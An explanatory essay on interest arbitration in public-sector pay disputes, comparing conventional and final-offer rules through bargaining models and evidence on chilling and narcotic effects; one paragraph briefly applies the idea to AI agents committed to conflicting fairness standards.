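# Arbitration as a way to settle conflicting claims about fairness, from pay disputes to AI agents

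## What arbitration does when both sides claim to be fair

In arbitration, two parties to a dispute let a third party decide it and accept the decision as binding. Businesses use it for commercial claims, and unions and employers for pay and workplace grievances. Bloom and Cavanagh (1987), in *Negotiator Behavior Under Arbitration*, report more than 100,000 labor-management cases in the United States in 1985, about four times as many as fifteen years before. By then, nearly half the states had set up arbitration for the pay of some public employees, mostly police officers and firefighters, whose strikes legislatures were least willing to risk.

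A typical dispute involved the police of Hillsdale, a borough in Bergen County, New Jersey. Their union compared their salaries and benefits with those of officers across the county and argued that the borough's offer would leave them behind. In *Hillsdale PBA Local 207 v. Borough of Hillsdale*, the union argued that a comparison with a smaller group of towns gave the same result. In *Local 207 v. Borough of Hillsdale*, the borough first cited its high tax rate, small amount of taxable property per resident and lack of vacant land to develop. It also argued that its police were well paid compared with those in the other Pascack Valley towns, and that their salaries had risen almost 66 percent over nine years while consumer prices rose 46.2 percent.

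All of these facts can be true at once. Pay in the next town is evidence of what the work is worth, and the tax base is evidence of what the borough can afford, but no further figure settles how much weight each should get. Legislatures sometimes set the weights by law. The Michigan Legislature's *Compulsory Arbitration of Labor Disputes in Police and Fire Departments* (1969), as it now stands, lists both ability to pay and wages in comparable communities, and requires arbitrators to give ability to pay the most significance. In New York, according to the State Senate's summary of a 2013 bill, arbitrators must give ability to pay 70 percent of the weight when a local government is in fiscal trouble, though a union could think the right weight is 30 percent without getting any fact wrong. One way for a government to qualify as in fiscal trouble, according to a court opinion on FindLaw, is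 to have a property tax rate above that of 75 percent of other public employers.

Agreeing on a single standard doesn't help much either. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, studied teacher contracts in Pennsylvania, where both sides argued from pay in comparable school districts. The districts that unions listed as comparable paid more than the ones school boards listed, and strikes were more common where the gap between the two lists was wider. This is a correlation, and a bad relationship might produce both the lists and the strikes, but it suggests that people can sincerely apply the same rule and reach very different conclusions.

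### What the third party may do

Mediation is the mildest form of outside help. A mediator tries to help the parties reach their own deal but cannot impose one. Arbitration, by contrast, guarantees a settlement because the result is binding (Dickinson, 2014, *Alternative dispute resolution*).

Rights arbitration decides whether someone has broken an existing agreement. Post-Journal's *Arbitrator rules in favor of city firefighters* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an arbitrator ruled that the contract requires the city of Jamestown, New York, to fill fire department vacancies from an existing civil service list. Interest arbitration sets the terms of a new agreement, so the arbitrator has no text to interpret yet. Winnipeg and its largest union chose it in June 2026 for workers who had been without a contract since February 2025. If talks fail, an arbitrator will write the terms, and in exchange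 there will be no strike or lockout in this round. Pursaga's *‘Historic milestone’ as city, union agree to arbitration if negotiations stall* (2026) reports that some worried the city would end up paying more.

Many people who readily accept rights arbitration dislike interest arbitration because, as a Canadian government task force put it in 1968, "the rights themselves are at stake" in interest disputes. Downie's (1979) long review of the evidence, *The Behavioural, Economic and Institutional Effects of Compulsory Interest Arbitration*, quotes the passage. Everything that follows concerns interest arbitration, where the main choice is how much freedom to give the arbitrator.

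Under conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may impose any award, including a compromise. Under final-offer arbitration, each side submits an offer and the arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged. If several issues are open, the rules may require the arbitrator to choose one side's entire package, or may allow a separate choice on each issue, such as the union's figure for wages and the employer's for holidays.

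### One dispute under each rule

The contract for firefighters in Buffalo, New York, expired in June 2002. After negotiation and mediation failed, the union took the dispute to a three-member arbitration panel, as *In re Arbitration between Buffalo Professional Firefighters Ass'n & Masiello* recounts. The union wanted raises of 3.4 percent in each of two years and another $5,000 in base pay. The city offered no increase. The panel's majority awarded 2.1 percent in the first year and 3.4 percent in the second, but not the $5,000. It named parity with the police and the city's ability to pay among its key considerations, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Buffalo Professional Firefighters Association, Inc., Local 282, IAFF (Masiello)*.

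That was conventional arbitration. Now suppose that the panel had to choose between the offers, and that its actual award was also its ideal award, meaning the settlement it would choose on the facts alone before looking at what the parties asked for. Suppose too that it picks whichever offer lies closer to that ideal. For a firefighter who starts on $50,000 (a round figure for illustration), the results are these:

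| Rule | Year one | Year two | Added to base | Salary after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.1% | 3.4% | $0 | $52,786 |
| Final-offer, issue by issue | 3.4% | 3.4% | $0 | $53,458 |
| Final-offer, whole package | 0% | 0% | $0 | $50,000 |

If the panel decides issue by issue, the union wins the first year because the panel's 2.1 percent is closer to the union's 3.4 percent than to the city's zero. The union also wins the second year outright, but loses the $5,000. If the panel must choose a whole package, the city wins. The union's full demand would bring the salary to $58,804, about $6,000 above what the panel thinks is right, while the city's offer of no raise is only $2,786 below it. The firefighters then go two years without a raise, even though the panel thought they deserved one. If the union had dropped the $5,000, its package would have been $672 from the panel's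 figure, and it would have won everything else it asked for.

The union made those demands to a panel that could trim them. Under final-offer arbitration, the union would probably have asked for less, and the city would have been foolish to offer zero. Advocates of the rule count on that change in behavior.

### Splitting the difference, and Stevens's cure

The old complaint about conventional arbitration is that arbitrators split the difference. If a union asks for a 6 percent raise and the employer offers 2, an arbitrator who picks the midpoint awards 4. If the union asks for 10 instead, the award rises to 6. Each extra point the union demands adds half a point to the award, without penalty, and the employer can lower the award in the same way by offering less.

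In *Compulsory Arbitration and Police Labor Relations*, Feuille traced how the prospect of arbitration can undermine negotiation. If one side believes, for whatever reason, that an arbitrator will treat it better than a deal would, it holds on to an excessive demand. The other side's only realistic response is to do the same, so the two bargain for show while their stated positions stay far apart. Little deters them, because there will be no strike and the award will probably fall somewhere between the two positions.

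Bloom and Cavanagh pointed out that the argument needs two further conditions. A party must be unable to take back at the hearing what it conceded in negotiation, and the arbitrator must draw conclusions from how the parties behaved beforehand. They thought both conditions usually held in practice. As a small remedy, they suggested holding the hearing without any reference to the earlier talks.

Anderson (1974), then chairman of New York City's Office of Collective Bargaining, defended compromise in *Lessons from Interest Arbitration in the Public Sector*. He argued that new contract terms may call for compromise, since negotiators reach them by compromise anyway. He has a point about the quality of awards, but this doesn't answer the complaint about incentives, which would hold even if every midpoint were fair. The New Jersey police awards discussed later bear on the separate question of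 whether arbitrators really do split the difference.

The economist Carl Stevens proposed the best-known cure in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?* (1966). A strike hurts both sides, so the threat of one gives both a reason to settle. Stevens argued that arbitration could do the same if uncertainty about the outcome made disagreement risky. If the arbitrator must choose one side's entire offer, each side risks losing completely. That fear would lead them to "seek security in agreement," a phrase that Farber and Katz (1977) quote from the proposal in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*. Sides that still went to a hearing would at least make moderate offers, because an extreme offer would make the arbitrator more likely to choose the other side's.

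Stevens himself distrusted the whole-package version because, if both packages were extreme, the arbitrator would have to impose unworkable terms. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2018) reaches the opposite conclusion using a mathematical model with two issues. In the model, each side does best by making every part of its package reasonable, and the greater risk pushes both sides harder to settle. The model assumes that both sides put the same money value on each issue and accurately judge what the arbitrator is likely to think. The conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions. With Buffalo's numbers, a union that misjudges the panel, or whose members insist on the $5,000, gets the bad award that Stevens feared.

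### Why parties settle, and why they might stop

Suppose a union and a city both expect an arbitrator to award a raise of about 4 percent, but know that the figure could turn out to be 2 or 6. The union can't easily afford a 2, so it would accept a guaranteed 3.5. The city would pay a guaranteed 4.5 to avoid the risk of a 6. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement from 3.5 to 4.5 percent to going to arbitration. These settlements make up the bargaining range, which economists often call the "contract zone".

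Optimism about the arbitrator's decision can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides would accept. If the union expects 5 and the city expects 3, and each will give up half a point for certainty, the union won't accept less than 4.5 and the city won't offer more than 3.5, so no range remains. Farber and Katz warned that parties new to a procedure may guess badly about its arbitrators, so the first two or three years under any new rule can mislead anyone evaluating it. Even when a range exists, the parties may not reach a deal. Bloom and Cavanagh noted that bargaining itself takes time and money, and the parties may still fight over where in the range to settle.

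The dispute rate is the share of negotiations that end without agreement and go to arbitration. Anderson reported that in the first 27 months of New York City's arbitration law, negotiators concluded 239 contracts and panels issued 15 awards, a rate of about 6 percent. Bloom and Cavanagh reported that 15 to 30 percent is more usual in states with compulsory interest arbitration.

Two effects could push that rate up. One is the chilling effect, in which parties concede less in negotiation because they expect an arbitrator to decide. A city negotiator with authority to go to 3 percent offers only 1 percent, because the arbitrator may treat whatever she offers as the floor. She can have this incentive even if she has never been through arbitration before.

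The narcotic effect means that using arbitration once makes parties more likely to use it again. The name goes back to Willard Wirtz, the US Secretary of Labor in the 1960s, who called arbitration an "easy and habit-forming release from the obligation of hard responsible bargaining." Downie gives the example of police bargaining in Vancouver, where the parties turned to arbitrators very often over twenty-five years, though not in every round. Such a record is only suggestive, because some unions and employers have harder disputes year after year and would keep returning to arbitration even if it formed no habit. To find a narcotic effect, a researcher has to separate habit from the difficulty of the disputes.

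### How to judge a rule

Most writers begin with how often the parties need arbitration. The paradox of arbitration, according to Powers, is that the best mechanism is the one people use least. Farber and Katz remarked that the reasons for preferring less use were not entirely clear. One good reason is that people find terms they negotiated themselves easier to accept, which matters when they must go on working together. But the rate of arbitration should be compared with the rate of strikes rather than with zero, because strikes are the alternative. Downie cites a study of 1,400 Ontario agreements from the early 1970s in which 11.3 percent came only after a work stoppage.

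A second test is how far apart the offers are, or how many issues remain open, when a case reaches the arbitrator. These measures can show progress that the dispute rate misses. In Wisconsin, which used whole-package final-offer arbitration, 76 percent of the cases up to 1976 involved three issues or fewer, while the median in Pennsylvania, which used conventional arbitration, was 6.5 issues. The two states also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the arbitration rule.

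A rule that scares nearly everyone into settling may produce terrible awards in the few cases that still go to arbitration. Feuille saw the choice between conventional and final-offer arbitration as a tradeoff between avoiding inequitable awards and encouraging negotiation. He favored encouraging negotiation, reported that arbitrators had rarely faced two unacceptable packages, and conceded that no formula could settle which goal matters more. Farber and Katz add that an arbitration procedure also changes the deals people make without using it. If arbitrators tend to award 4 percent where free bargaining would have produced 3, negotiators will soon settle near 4.

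Last, the losing side has to comply. Police struck in Montreal in 1969 and in several Michigan cities in the early 1970s, although arbitration was available to all of them. Feuille treated these as isolated cases, and strikes over issues that an arbitrator could decide were almost unknown. Final-offer arbitration may make compliance harder to secure than conventional arbitration does because, as Dickinson notes, it guarantees that one side's offer is rejected.

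All these procedures assume that negotiators can still change their minds, though a union leader who has promised members a figure may find it hard to back down. AI agents might be unable to back down at all if they can bind themselves to a fairness standard in a way that other agents can verify. Two agents bound to incompatible standards could not then make a deal. To avoid this, an agent could add a clause to its commitment that sends any clash of standards to an arbitrator, and the rule the arbitrator followed would then matter a great deal.

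## How each rule should shape the parties' demands

Before a hearing, each side decides what to ask for. Its best choice depends on what the other side asks for and on what the arbitrator is likely to think. Economists model this as a game and look for an equilibrium, meaning a pair of offers where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

For example, a union and a city might disagree about next year's raise, with neither knowing the arbitrator's ideal award. Both believe it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) centered on 4 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so they expect it to fall between 3 and 5 percent about two times in three.

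### When the arbitrator may compromise

Most models of conventional arbitration treat the award as a weighted average:

award = w × ideal award + (1 − w) × midpoint of the two offers

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the arbitrator splits the difference between the offers and ignores the facts. At w = 1 she ignores the offers, so the parties' demands don't affect the award. Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, derived the formula from an arbitrator's wish to be hired again. Both sides usually have some power to reject her next time, so she avoids awards that stray too far from either offer or from what the facts support.

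Suppose w is fixed at 0.75. An extra point in the union's demand then adds an eighth of a point to the award, compared with half a point if the arbitrator split the difference. The gain is small, but the union gives up nothing to get it. A union asking for 10 percent would do better asking for 20, and better still asking for 40, so no pair of offers is an equilibrium. If both sides exaggerate equally, the midpoint doesn't change and neither side gains anything.

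Armstrong (2004), in *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants*, proved that a union would not hold back, however much it disliked risk, for any fixed w below 1. The union gets the extra eighth of a point whether the arbitrator turns out to be generous or mean, so asking for more adds no risk.

Real unions don't ask for 400 percent, so a fixed w can't be right. Bazerman and Farber (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, thought unions hold back because arbitrators discount unreasonable offers, and arbitrators told them the same. In the formula, w would then rise as the offers move apart. The arbitrator has good reason to stay near the offers when they are close together, because the parties have nearly agreed, but she relies more on her own view when they are far apart.

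Demands can stay bounded only if w rises in this way, but that may not be enough. Suppose the two offers are equally far above and below 4 percent. Their midpoint then equals the expected ideal award, so shifting weight from one to the other doesn't change the average award. The union still gains ½(1 − w) points, on average, for each extra point it demands. If it cares only about the average, it will keep raising its demand until w reaches 1. Armstrong showed that if w approaches 1 but never reaches it, such parties' demands move apart without limit.

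Dislike of risk does help here. The arbitrator's own view is the uncertain part of the award, and a union that pushes the offers apart makes her rely on it more. The union must weigh a slightly higher average award against a less predictable one, and at some point it stops pushing. Armstrong suspected that cautious parties would also diverge without limit, though he couldn't prove it. Bazerman and Farber's calculations suggest instead that cautious parties stop before w reaches 1.

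Compromise awards are hard to interpret. Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, argued that parties place their offers on either side of the award they expect. An arbitrator who never looked at the offers could then regularly make awards near their midpoint.

### When the arbitrator must choose

Under final-offer arbitration, call the city's offer e and the union's offer u, and let x be the midpoint between them. The arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to her ideal award, so the city wins if the ideal award falls below x. Write F(x) for the probability of that. The average award is then:

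e × F(x) + u × [1 − F(x)]

Suppose for now that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about this average. If the union raises its offer slightly, it collects the increase whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F(x). But the midpoint also moves up, by half as much, and the union loses some cases that it would have won. The chance of this is ½f(x) for each point of increase, where f is the density of the ideal award, a measure of how thickly the possible values cluster around a given figure. Each case lost this way costs the union the whole gap, u − e. Its best offer is the one at which gain and loss balance, and the city faces the same calculation in reverse:

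union: 1 − F(x) = ½ × (u − e) × f(x)

city: F(x) = ½ × (u − e) × f(x)

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(x) must equal 1 − F(x), and both must be one half. The midpoint of the offers is therefore m, the median of the ideal award. Putting one half back into either equation gives the distance between the offers:

u − e = 1 / f(m)

For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, f(m) is 1/(s√(2π)), so the gap is √(2π) × s, or about 2.5 standard deviations. In the example, the city offers about 2.75 percent and the union asks for about 5.25. If the union asked for 5.75, it would win only 40 percent of the time, and the average award would fall from 4 to about 3.95. If it asked for 4.75, it would win 60 percent of the time but get a smaller award when it won, and the average would again be about 3.95.

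Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, developed this model independently. In the model, fear of losing does not bring the two offers together, as people following Stevens had hoped it would. Brams and Merrill found that for most common distributions of the ideal award, the offers are at least two standard deviations apart, and they can be much further apart. For example, if the ideal award were equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 6 percent, the city would offer 2 percent and the union would ask for 6.

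The offers don't meet because a moderate offer protects the other side if it loses. Suppose the city offers exactly 4 percent. The union then gets 4 percent even if it loses, so it can safely ask for more. Its best reply is to ask for about 5.5 percent, which wins only 23 percent of the time but raises the average award to 4.34 percent. The city would therefore do better to offer less than 4 percent.

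The equations above establish only that neither side gains from a small change to its offer. Brams and Merrill also worked out the conditions under which neither gains from a large one. *Response to “Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration”*, a short reply in the same journal, objected that final-offer arbitration can be very effective if the arbitrator decides in a different way. The objection is fair, since everything here depends on her choosing the closer offer, and several later proposals change that rule. But the model rules out only complete convergence. Offers 2.5 points apart are still far more useful than the unlimited demands that result when w is fixed.

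The gap between the offers shrinks in proportion to the uncertainty. If the standard deviation were half a point, the offers would be about 3.4 and 4.6. They would converge completely only if both sides knew the ideal award. If it were exactly 4, both would offer 4, because a city that offered 3.9 would lose to a union that asked for 4.05. Powers credits this result to Vincent Crawford, who used it in 1979 to argue that the final-offer rule would lead to the same outcome as the conventional one.

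### What caution does to the offers

Most people would accept a little less than 4 percent to be sure of getting it. Suppose that each side would give up half a point to avoid an uncertain award with a standard deviation of 1. Armstrong computed equilibrium offers for parties this risk-averse. Scaled to the example, they are about 3.37 and 4.63, half as far apart as the offers of risk-neutral parties. Each side accepts a worse result when it wins to improve its chance of winning, but because both do this, each still wins half the time.

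Now suppose the city is bolder than the union and would give up only a quarter of a point for certainty. It offers 3.03, and the union asks for 4.45, less than it would ask for against an equally cautious city. The midpoint drops to 3.74, so the union wins about 60 percent of its cases. But the average award is only about 3.89, which is less than the union would average against an equally cautious city.

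Farber had already identified this pattern in 1980, and it is a reason to be wary of win rates. A union that wins most of its cases may have a sympathetic arbitrator, or it may be more afraid of losing than the employer is. To tell which, we need to know the offers as well as who won, and we need some independent estimate of what the arbitrator thought was right.

### How much room is left for a deal

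Caution also creates the bargaining range. Farber and Katz derived its width by asking what each side would accept for certain in place of the gamble. They used a standard formula in which a party with risk aversion r values an award of y at 1 − exp(−r × y). This curve flattens as y grows, so losing a point hurts more than gaining one helps. If the award follows a normal distribution with mean M and standard deviation s, the gamble is worth, on average:

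1 − exp(−r × M + ½ × r² × s²)

A guaranteed award of M − ½ × r × s² is worth exactly the same. So ½ × r × s² is the most that the party would give up for certainty. The union accepts anything above M minus its own figure, and the city pays anything below M plus its own. If r₁ is the union's risk aversion and r₂ the city's, the range between those limits has this width:

½ × (r₁ + r₂) × s²

With r₁ and r₂ both at 1 and a standard deviation of 1 point, each side would give up half a point, which gives the familiar range of 3.5 to 4.5 percent. A range exists even if only one side dislikes risk, provided the other doesn't enjoy it too much. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* attributes the high settlement rate in baseball to at least one side's dislike of risk.

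The range is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation shrinks the range by three quarters. Farber and Katz expected the range to shrink gradually as parties got to know their arbitrators, and thought that people might then use arbitration more. If uncertainty vanished, so would the range. The parties could still sign an agreement, but only on the terms that the arbitrator would have imposed, so it couldn't reflect anything that they understood and she didn't. Farber and Katz therefore opposed letting the arbitrator mediate first, because mediation reveals what she thinks. But Farber pointed out in 1980 that under the final-offer rule, uncertainty widens the range but also moves the offers further apart, so the awards are more extreme when talks fail.

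Uncertainty also affects the parties unequally. Wages are most of a union member's income, while the taxes that pay for them are a small part of a resident's expenses, so Farber and Katz thought the union would usually be the more cautious side. Suppose the union would give up half a point to avoid the risk and the city a quarter. The range is then 3.5 to 4.25, and if they split it evenly the raise is 3.875, less than the expected award of 4. The union has to capture two thirds of the range to get 4. If the city doesn't mind risk at all, the range ends at 4 and the union can't get more, however well it bargains.

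Hearing costs and over-optimism also move the limits. Each side will concede a bit more to avoid paying for a hearing, so the range widens by the sum of both sides' costs. Over-optimism narrows the range by the difference between the award the union expects and the award the city expects.

That difference can be large. Exactly half of all final offers win, but in an experiment that Bazerman and Farber describe, negotiators on average put their own chance of winning at 68 percent. If the union and the city in the example both believed this about offers of 5.25 and 2.75, the union would expect an average award of 4.45 and the city would expect 3.55. A deal could satisfy both only if their caution and hearing costs were together worth more than 0.9 points. Powers cites a later model by David Dickinson in which optimism also moves the final offers further apart. This makes sense because each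 side centers its offer on its own hopeful guess.

### Is final-offer arbitration really the riskier rule?

If final-offer arbitration is riskier, as Stevens intended, it should widen the range. It does for parties who barely mind risk. Their final offers are 2.75 and 5.25, so the award always lands 1.25 points from the median. If the arbitrator simply imposed her own view, the awards would have a standard deviation of 1. The squares of these two figures are about 1.6 and 1, so the range is more than 50% wider under final-offer arbitration.

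But strongly risk-averse parties moderate their offers to 3.37 and 4.63, so the award is only 0.63 points from the median whoever wins. This makes arbitration safer than it would be if the arbitrator could impose her own view, and the bargaining range is 3.81 to 4.19 instead of 3.5 to 4.5. Farber and Katz suspected as early as 1979 that something like this might happen, since the parties control the final offers and can choose how much risk to take.

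Bazerman and Farber calculated the consequences for a raise with an expected value of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 2 points. For the conventional rule, they let w rise with the gap at a rate they had estimated from arbitrators' decisions. The left-hand column below shows how much each side would give up to avoid a gamble on the arbitrator's ideal award, calculated from their measure of risk aversion. All figures are in percentage points.

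| Each side would give up | Range, final-offer | Range, conventional | Gap between offers, final-offer | Gap between offers, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.74 | 1.78 | 2.5 | 13.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.72 | 3.18 | 1.8 | 9.8 |

The range is wider under final-offer arbitration only in the top row, where the parties hardly care about risk. In the bottom row, it is less than a quarter as wide as under conventional arbitration. Yet the studies available to Bazerman and Farber found that more negotiations settled under the final-offer rule. If the width of the range determined who settled, and negotiators were equally over-optimistic under both rules, more negotiations should have settled under the conventional rule.

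There are a few possible explanations. Nobody has good measurements of how much unions and cities dislike risk, so the top row might describe them well enough. Bazerman and Farber also admitted that other formulas for risk aversion could change the results. But they preferred explanations that have more to do with the gap between offers than with the range. That gap is much smaller under final-offer arbitration in every row, and the chilling effect should be weaker when it is small. A union that plans to ask the arbitrator for 17 percent won't want to mention 11 in negotiation, but one that plans to ask for 11 anyway can say so. They also thought the final-offer rule makes it obvious that a greedy offer can lose, whereas negotiators under conventional arbitration may not realize that an extreme demand carries less weight.

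Even when a range exists and both sides agree on what the arbitrator is likely to do, a deal can fail because neither side knows how much the other fears the risk of arbitration. In *The Use of Final Offer Arbitration as a Screening Device*, Curry and Pecorino (1993) showed how a city that suspects the union is afraid makes a hard offer to take advantage of that fear. If the union turns out not to mind the risk, it refuses, and they go to arbitration. Telling the city that it isn't afraid does little to help the union, since a frightened union would say the same.

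Parties can also lose a deal by committing to their demands. Bazerman and Farber describe a model by Crawford in which each side can commit to a demand before it knows how hard it will be to back down. If only one side commits, it gets favorable terms. If both commit and both then find it too hard to back down, they can't agree, even though some terms would have been better for both than no deal. In that model, a wider bargaining range doesn't reliably prevent this, because it may also increase what a side can gain from a successful commitment.

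### Several issues at once

When the arbitrator chooses issue by issue, each issue is a separate game and the single-issue result applies to each. Whole-package choice is harder to analyze because the arbitrator must compare bundles. Wittman (1986), in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, gave conditions under which an equilibrium exists for any number of issues. Powers solved a case with two issues, such as wages and pensions, in which the arbitrator picks the package closer to her ideal, measured by straight-line distance on a graph with one issue on each axis.

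If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of her ideal award on the two issues, and c is the correlation between them, each side's equilibrium offer on each issue lies this far from the expected award:

¼ × √(2π × (s₁² + 2 × c × s₁ × s₂ + s₂²))

Suppose both standard deviations are 1 percent of payroll and the correlation is 0.5. Each offer is then 1.25 points from the expected award under issue-by-issue choice and 1.09 points under whole-package choice, so whole-package offers are somewhat more moderate. But the extra risk that Powers counts on to encourage settlement is small. The standard deviation of the contract's total cost is 2.17 points under whole-package choice, compared with 2.05 under issue-by-issue choice.

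Whole-package choice moderates the parties' total demands, but it can make their offers on one issue more extreme if that issue is more predictable than the other. The formula gives the same distance for both issues, because two moderate excesses keep a package closer to the arbitrator's ideal than one large excess with the same total value. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for wages and 0.5 for pensions. Issue-by-issue offers would be 2.51 points from the expected award on wages and 0.63 on pensions. In a package, both would be 1.44 points away, which makes the wage offers much more reasonable but the pension offers more than twice as extreme.

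### Parties who spend money to persuade

In all of these models, the arbitrator knows what she thinks is right, and the parties have to guess. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014), in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, instead assume that the two sides know the true value of the claim and the arbitrator has to work it out from what they tell her. They can spend money to mislead her. A claim needs documents, experts and a plausible story, and these cost more the further the claim is from the truth, with the cost of an exaggeration quadrupling when its size doubles.

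Suppose first that exaggerating costs each side half the square of its claim's distance from the truth. Under either rule, the union claims half a point too much and the city half a point too little. The arbitrator knows how much each side has an incentive to exaggerate, so she can subtract it to find the true value. Under conventional arbitration she awards that value, but under final-offer arbitration she has to choose one of the two claims, even though she knows both are wrong by half a point. The conventional rule is better in this case because it produces a better decision for the same spending on persuasion.

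Final-offer arbitration has an advantage only if one side is better at exaggerating. Suppose exaggerating costs the union four times as much as it costs the city, perhaps because the city has its own lawyers and economists. Under the conventional rule, the union overstates by 0.17 points and the city understates by 0.33, and the award is still correct. Under the final-offer rule, both exaggerate by 0.2 points, which narrows the gap between their claims from 0.5 to 0.4. Total spending on persuasion falls by a tenth. But the award is now always wrong by 0.2 points. The union wins four times out of five, so the average award is 0.12 points too high, which favors the side that is worse at making its case.

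That trade is worthwhile only if the money saved matters more than the lost accuracy. With these numbers the saving is small, so someone would have to care little about accuracy to prefer the final-offer rule. Fluet and Gabuthy note that earlier work by Robert Gibbons, in which parties can exaggerate without penalty, also favored conventional arbitration.

Their result requires a very astute arbitrator. To recover the truth, she must know how easily each side can exaggerate and give more weight to the side that finds it harder. If she weighted both claims equally, as many people would think fair, the city would understate by half a point, the union would overstate by an eighth of a point, and the award would be about 0.19 points too low.

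## Public employees in New York and Ontario: does arbitration weaken negotiation?

In theory, conventional arbitration discourages each side from making concessions, because a moderate offer gains it little and may move the award toward the other side's position. Police and firefighters in New York State have bargained under conventional arbitration since 1974, long enough to test whether it weakens negotiation in practice.

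New York's Taylor Law set up collective bargaining for public employees in 1967 but banned strikes. If talks stalled, a mediator stepped in, and a fact-finder could then recommend nonbinding terms. Despite the ban, public employees struck nearly forty times in the first two years. In 1974 the legislature made arbitration compulsory for police and firefighters, at first as a three-year experiment. Each side appoints one member of a three-person panel, and the two sides jointly choose a neutral chair.

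Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues (2009), in *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration*, recount what researchers found when they compared the experiment with the years before it. Talks became 16 percent more likely to reach an impasse, where they stalled and formal procedures began. The parties were also about 15 percent more likely to go to arbitration than they had been to reach the last step of the old system, a legislative hearing. But the chance of a deal in mediation also rose, by 13 to 18 percent.

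In the same research, published in 1978, Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider found that reliance on the procedures had grown with each round of bargaining. This pattern resembled the narcotic effect that Wirtz had warned about. The growth is hard to blame on arbitration, though, because it began under fact-finding and only continued in the first round after the law changed.

### Habit or temperament

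In almost every data set, employers and unions that went to arbitration last time are more likely to go this time, but this doesn't by itself show that arbitration is habit-forming. Suppose 100 cities bargain with their police, and going to arbitration in one round has no effect on the next. In 20 of the cities, the two sides get on badly and go to arbitration 80 percent of the time. In the other 80, they go 5 percent of the time. In a typical round, 16 of the quarrelsome pairs and 4 of the calm ones go to arbitration. About 13 of those 20 go again in the next round, a rate of 65 percent. Of the 80 pairs that settled, only about 7 go, or 9 percent. The gap between the two rates could be mistaken for a habit, but it comes entirely from differences in how well the two sides get on.

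One way to avoid this problem is to compare each pair only with itself. Among pairs that went to arbitration in exactly two of four rounds, the two awards should fall in consecutive rounds half the time if past use has no effect and nothing else changes, because three of the six possible orders put them side by side. If consecutive awards are much more common than that, something connects one round to the next, but it might not be habit. A combative mayor who stays in office for two contracts would also produce back-to-back awards.

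Short records can introduce an error in the opposite direction. Suppose every pair has a 50 percent chance of going to arbitration in each round, regardless of what happened before, and a researcher follows each pair for three rounds. For each pair with an award in the first two rounds, she calculates how often another award followed, then averages across pairs. She would expect to get about 42 percent, not 50, and may wrongly conclude that using arbitration makes a pair less likely to use it again. The average is too low because a pair with three awards in a row supplies two repeats but counts only once. Early studies of a new law could have only three or four rounds of data, so they could easily miss a modest tendency to return to arbitration.

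Richard Butler and Ronald Ehrenberg reanalyzed the New York data in 1981, trying to correct flaws that critics had found in previous tests. They examined whether pairs that had used the procedures in earlier rounds were more likely to reach an impasse. *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) reports that Butler and Ehrenberg found a narcotic effect in the early years but a negative one later, when pairs that had used the procedures became less likely to use them again. Butler and Ehrenberg guessed that awards had disappointed people or that the novelty had worn off.

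Kochan and Baderschneider disputed their technique, and the two teams never agreed on the later years. Chelius and Extejt (1985), in *The Narcotic Effect of Impasse-Resolution Procedures*, refined the test and applied it again to New York, and also to Iowa, Indiana and Pennsylvania. They concluded that the narcotic effect disappears after the first years of bargaining under a new law. That fits Farber and Katz's warning about judging a procedure while the parties are still learning how its arbitrators behave.

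Bolton and Katok objected that researchers who blame arbitration for a link between past and present disputes assume that no such link would exist without it. Reder and Neumann had found that in American manufacturing, where there was no arbitration, experienced bargaining pairs had fewer strikes. Bargainers learn how the other side behaves and develop conventions that help them settle. If disputes fall with practice under any system, researchers need to know whether arbitration slows the fall, and in Bolton and Katok's laboratory test it did. Arbitration could therefore have been harmful even where Butler and Ehrenberg found a negative effect, if disputes would have fallen faster without it.

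### Teachers in British Columbia

Teachers in British Columbia provide a longer record, with 35 years of compulsory conventional arbitration. Neelin's 1987 working paper, *An Empirical Study of Dispute Resolution Under an Arbitration System*, found that a bargaining pair's use of arbitration in the previous round strongly predicted its use in the current one, while older awards had only a marginal effect. This suggests that permanent bad relations are not the whole explanation, because an award from three rounds ago would then reveal them about as well as a recent one. *Who Uses Interest Arbitration* (1989), by the same economist, then publishing as Currie, reported that teachers' bargaining units that had used arbitration in the last round were at least ten percent more likely than others to use it again.

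Currie and Farber (1992), in *Is Arbitration Addictive*, combined data on these teachers with a laboratory experiment. In a laboratory, researchers can give every pair of negotiators the same problem and the same kind of arbitrator, so the effects of a city's finances or a union's politics can't be mistaken for a habit of using arbitration. Currie and Farber found no sign in the experiment that using arbitration once led to using it again, and only weak evidence of this among the teachers.

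Currie and Farber therefore rejected two explanations for addiction to arbitration. One was that both sides learn from an award what arbitrators do, which removes some of the uncertainty that had made a settlement attractive. The other was that going to arbitration changes how the parties see each other. If the teachers did form a habit, the cause must be something the experiment left out. One candidate is political pressure, which the students in the laboratory didn't face. A union leader can tell her members that an arbitrator imposed a disappointing raise, and a school board can tell taxpayers the same about an expensive one.

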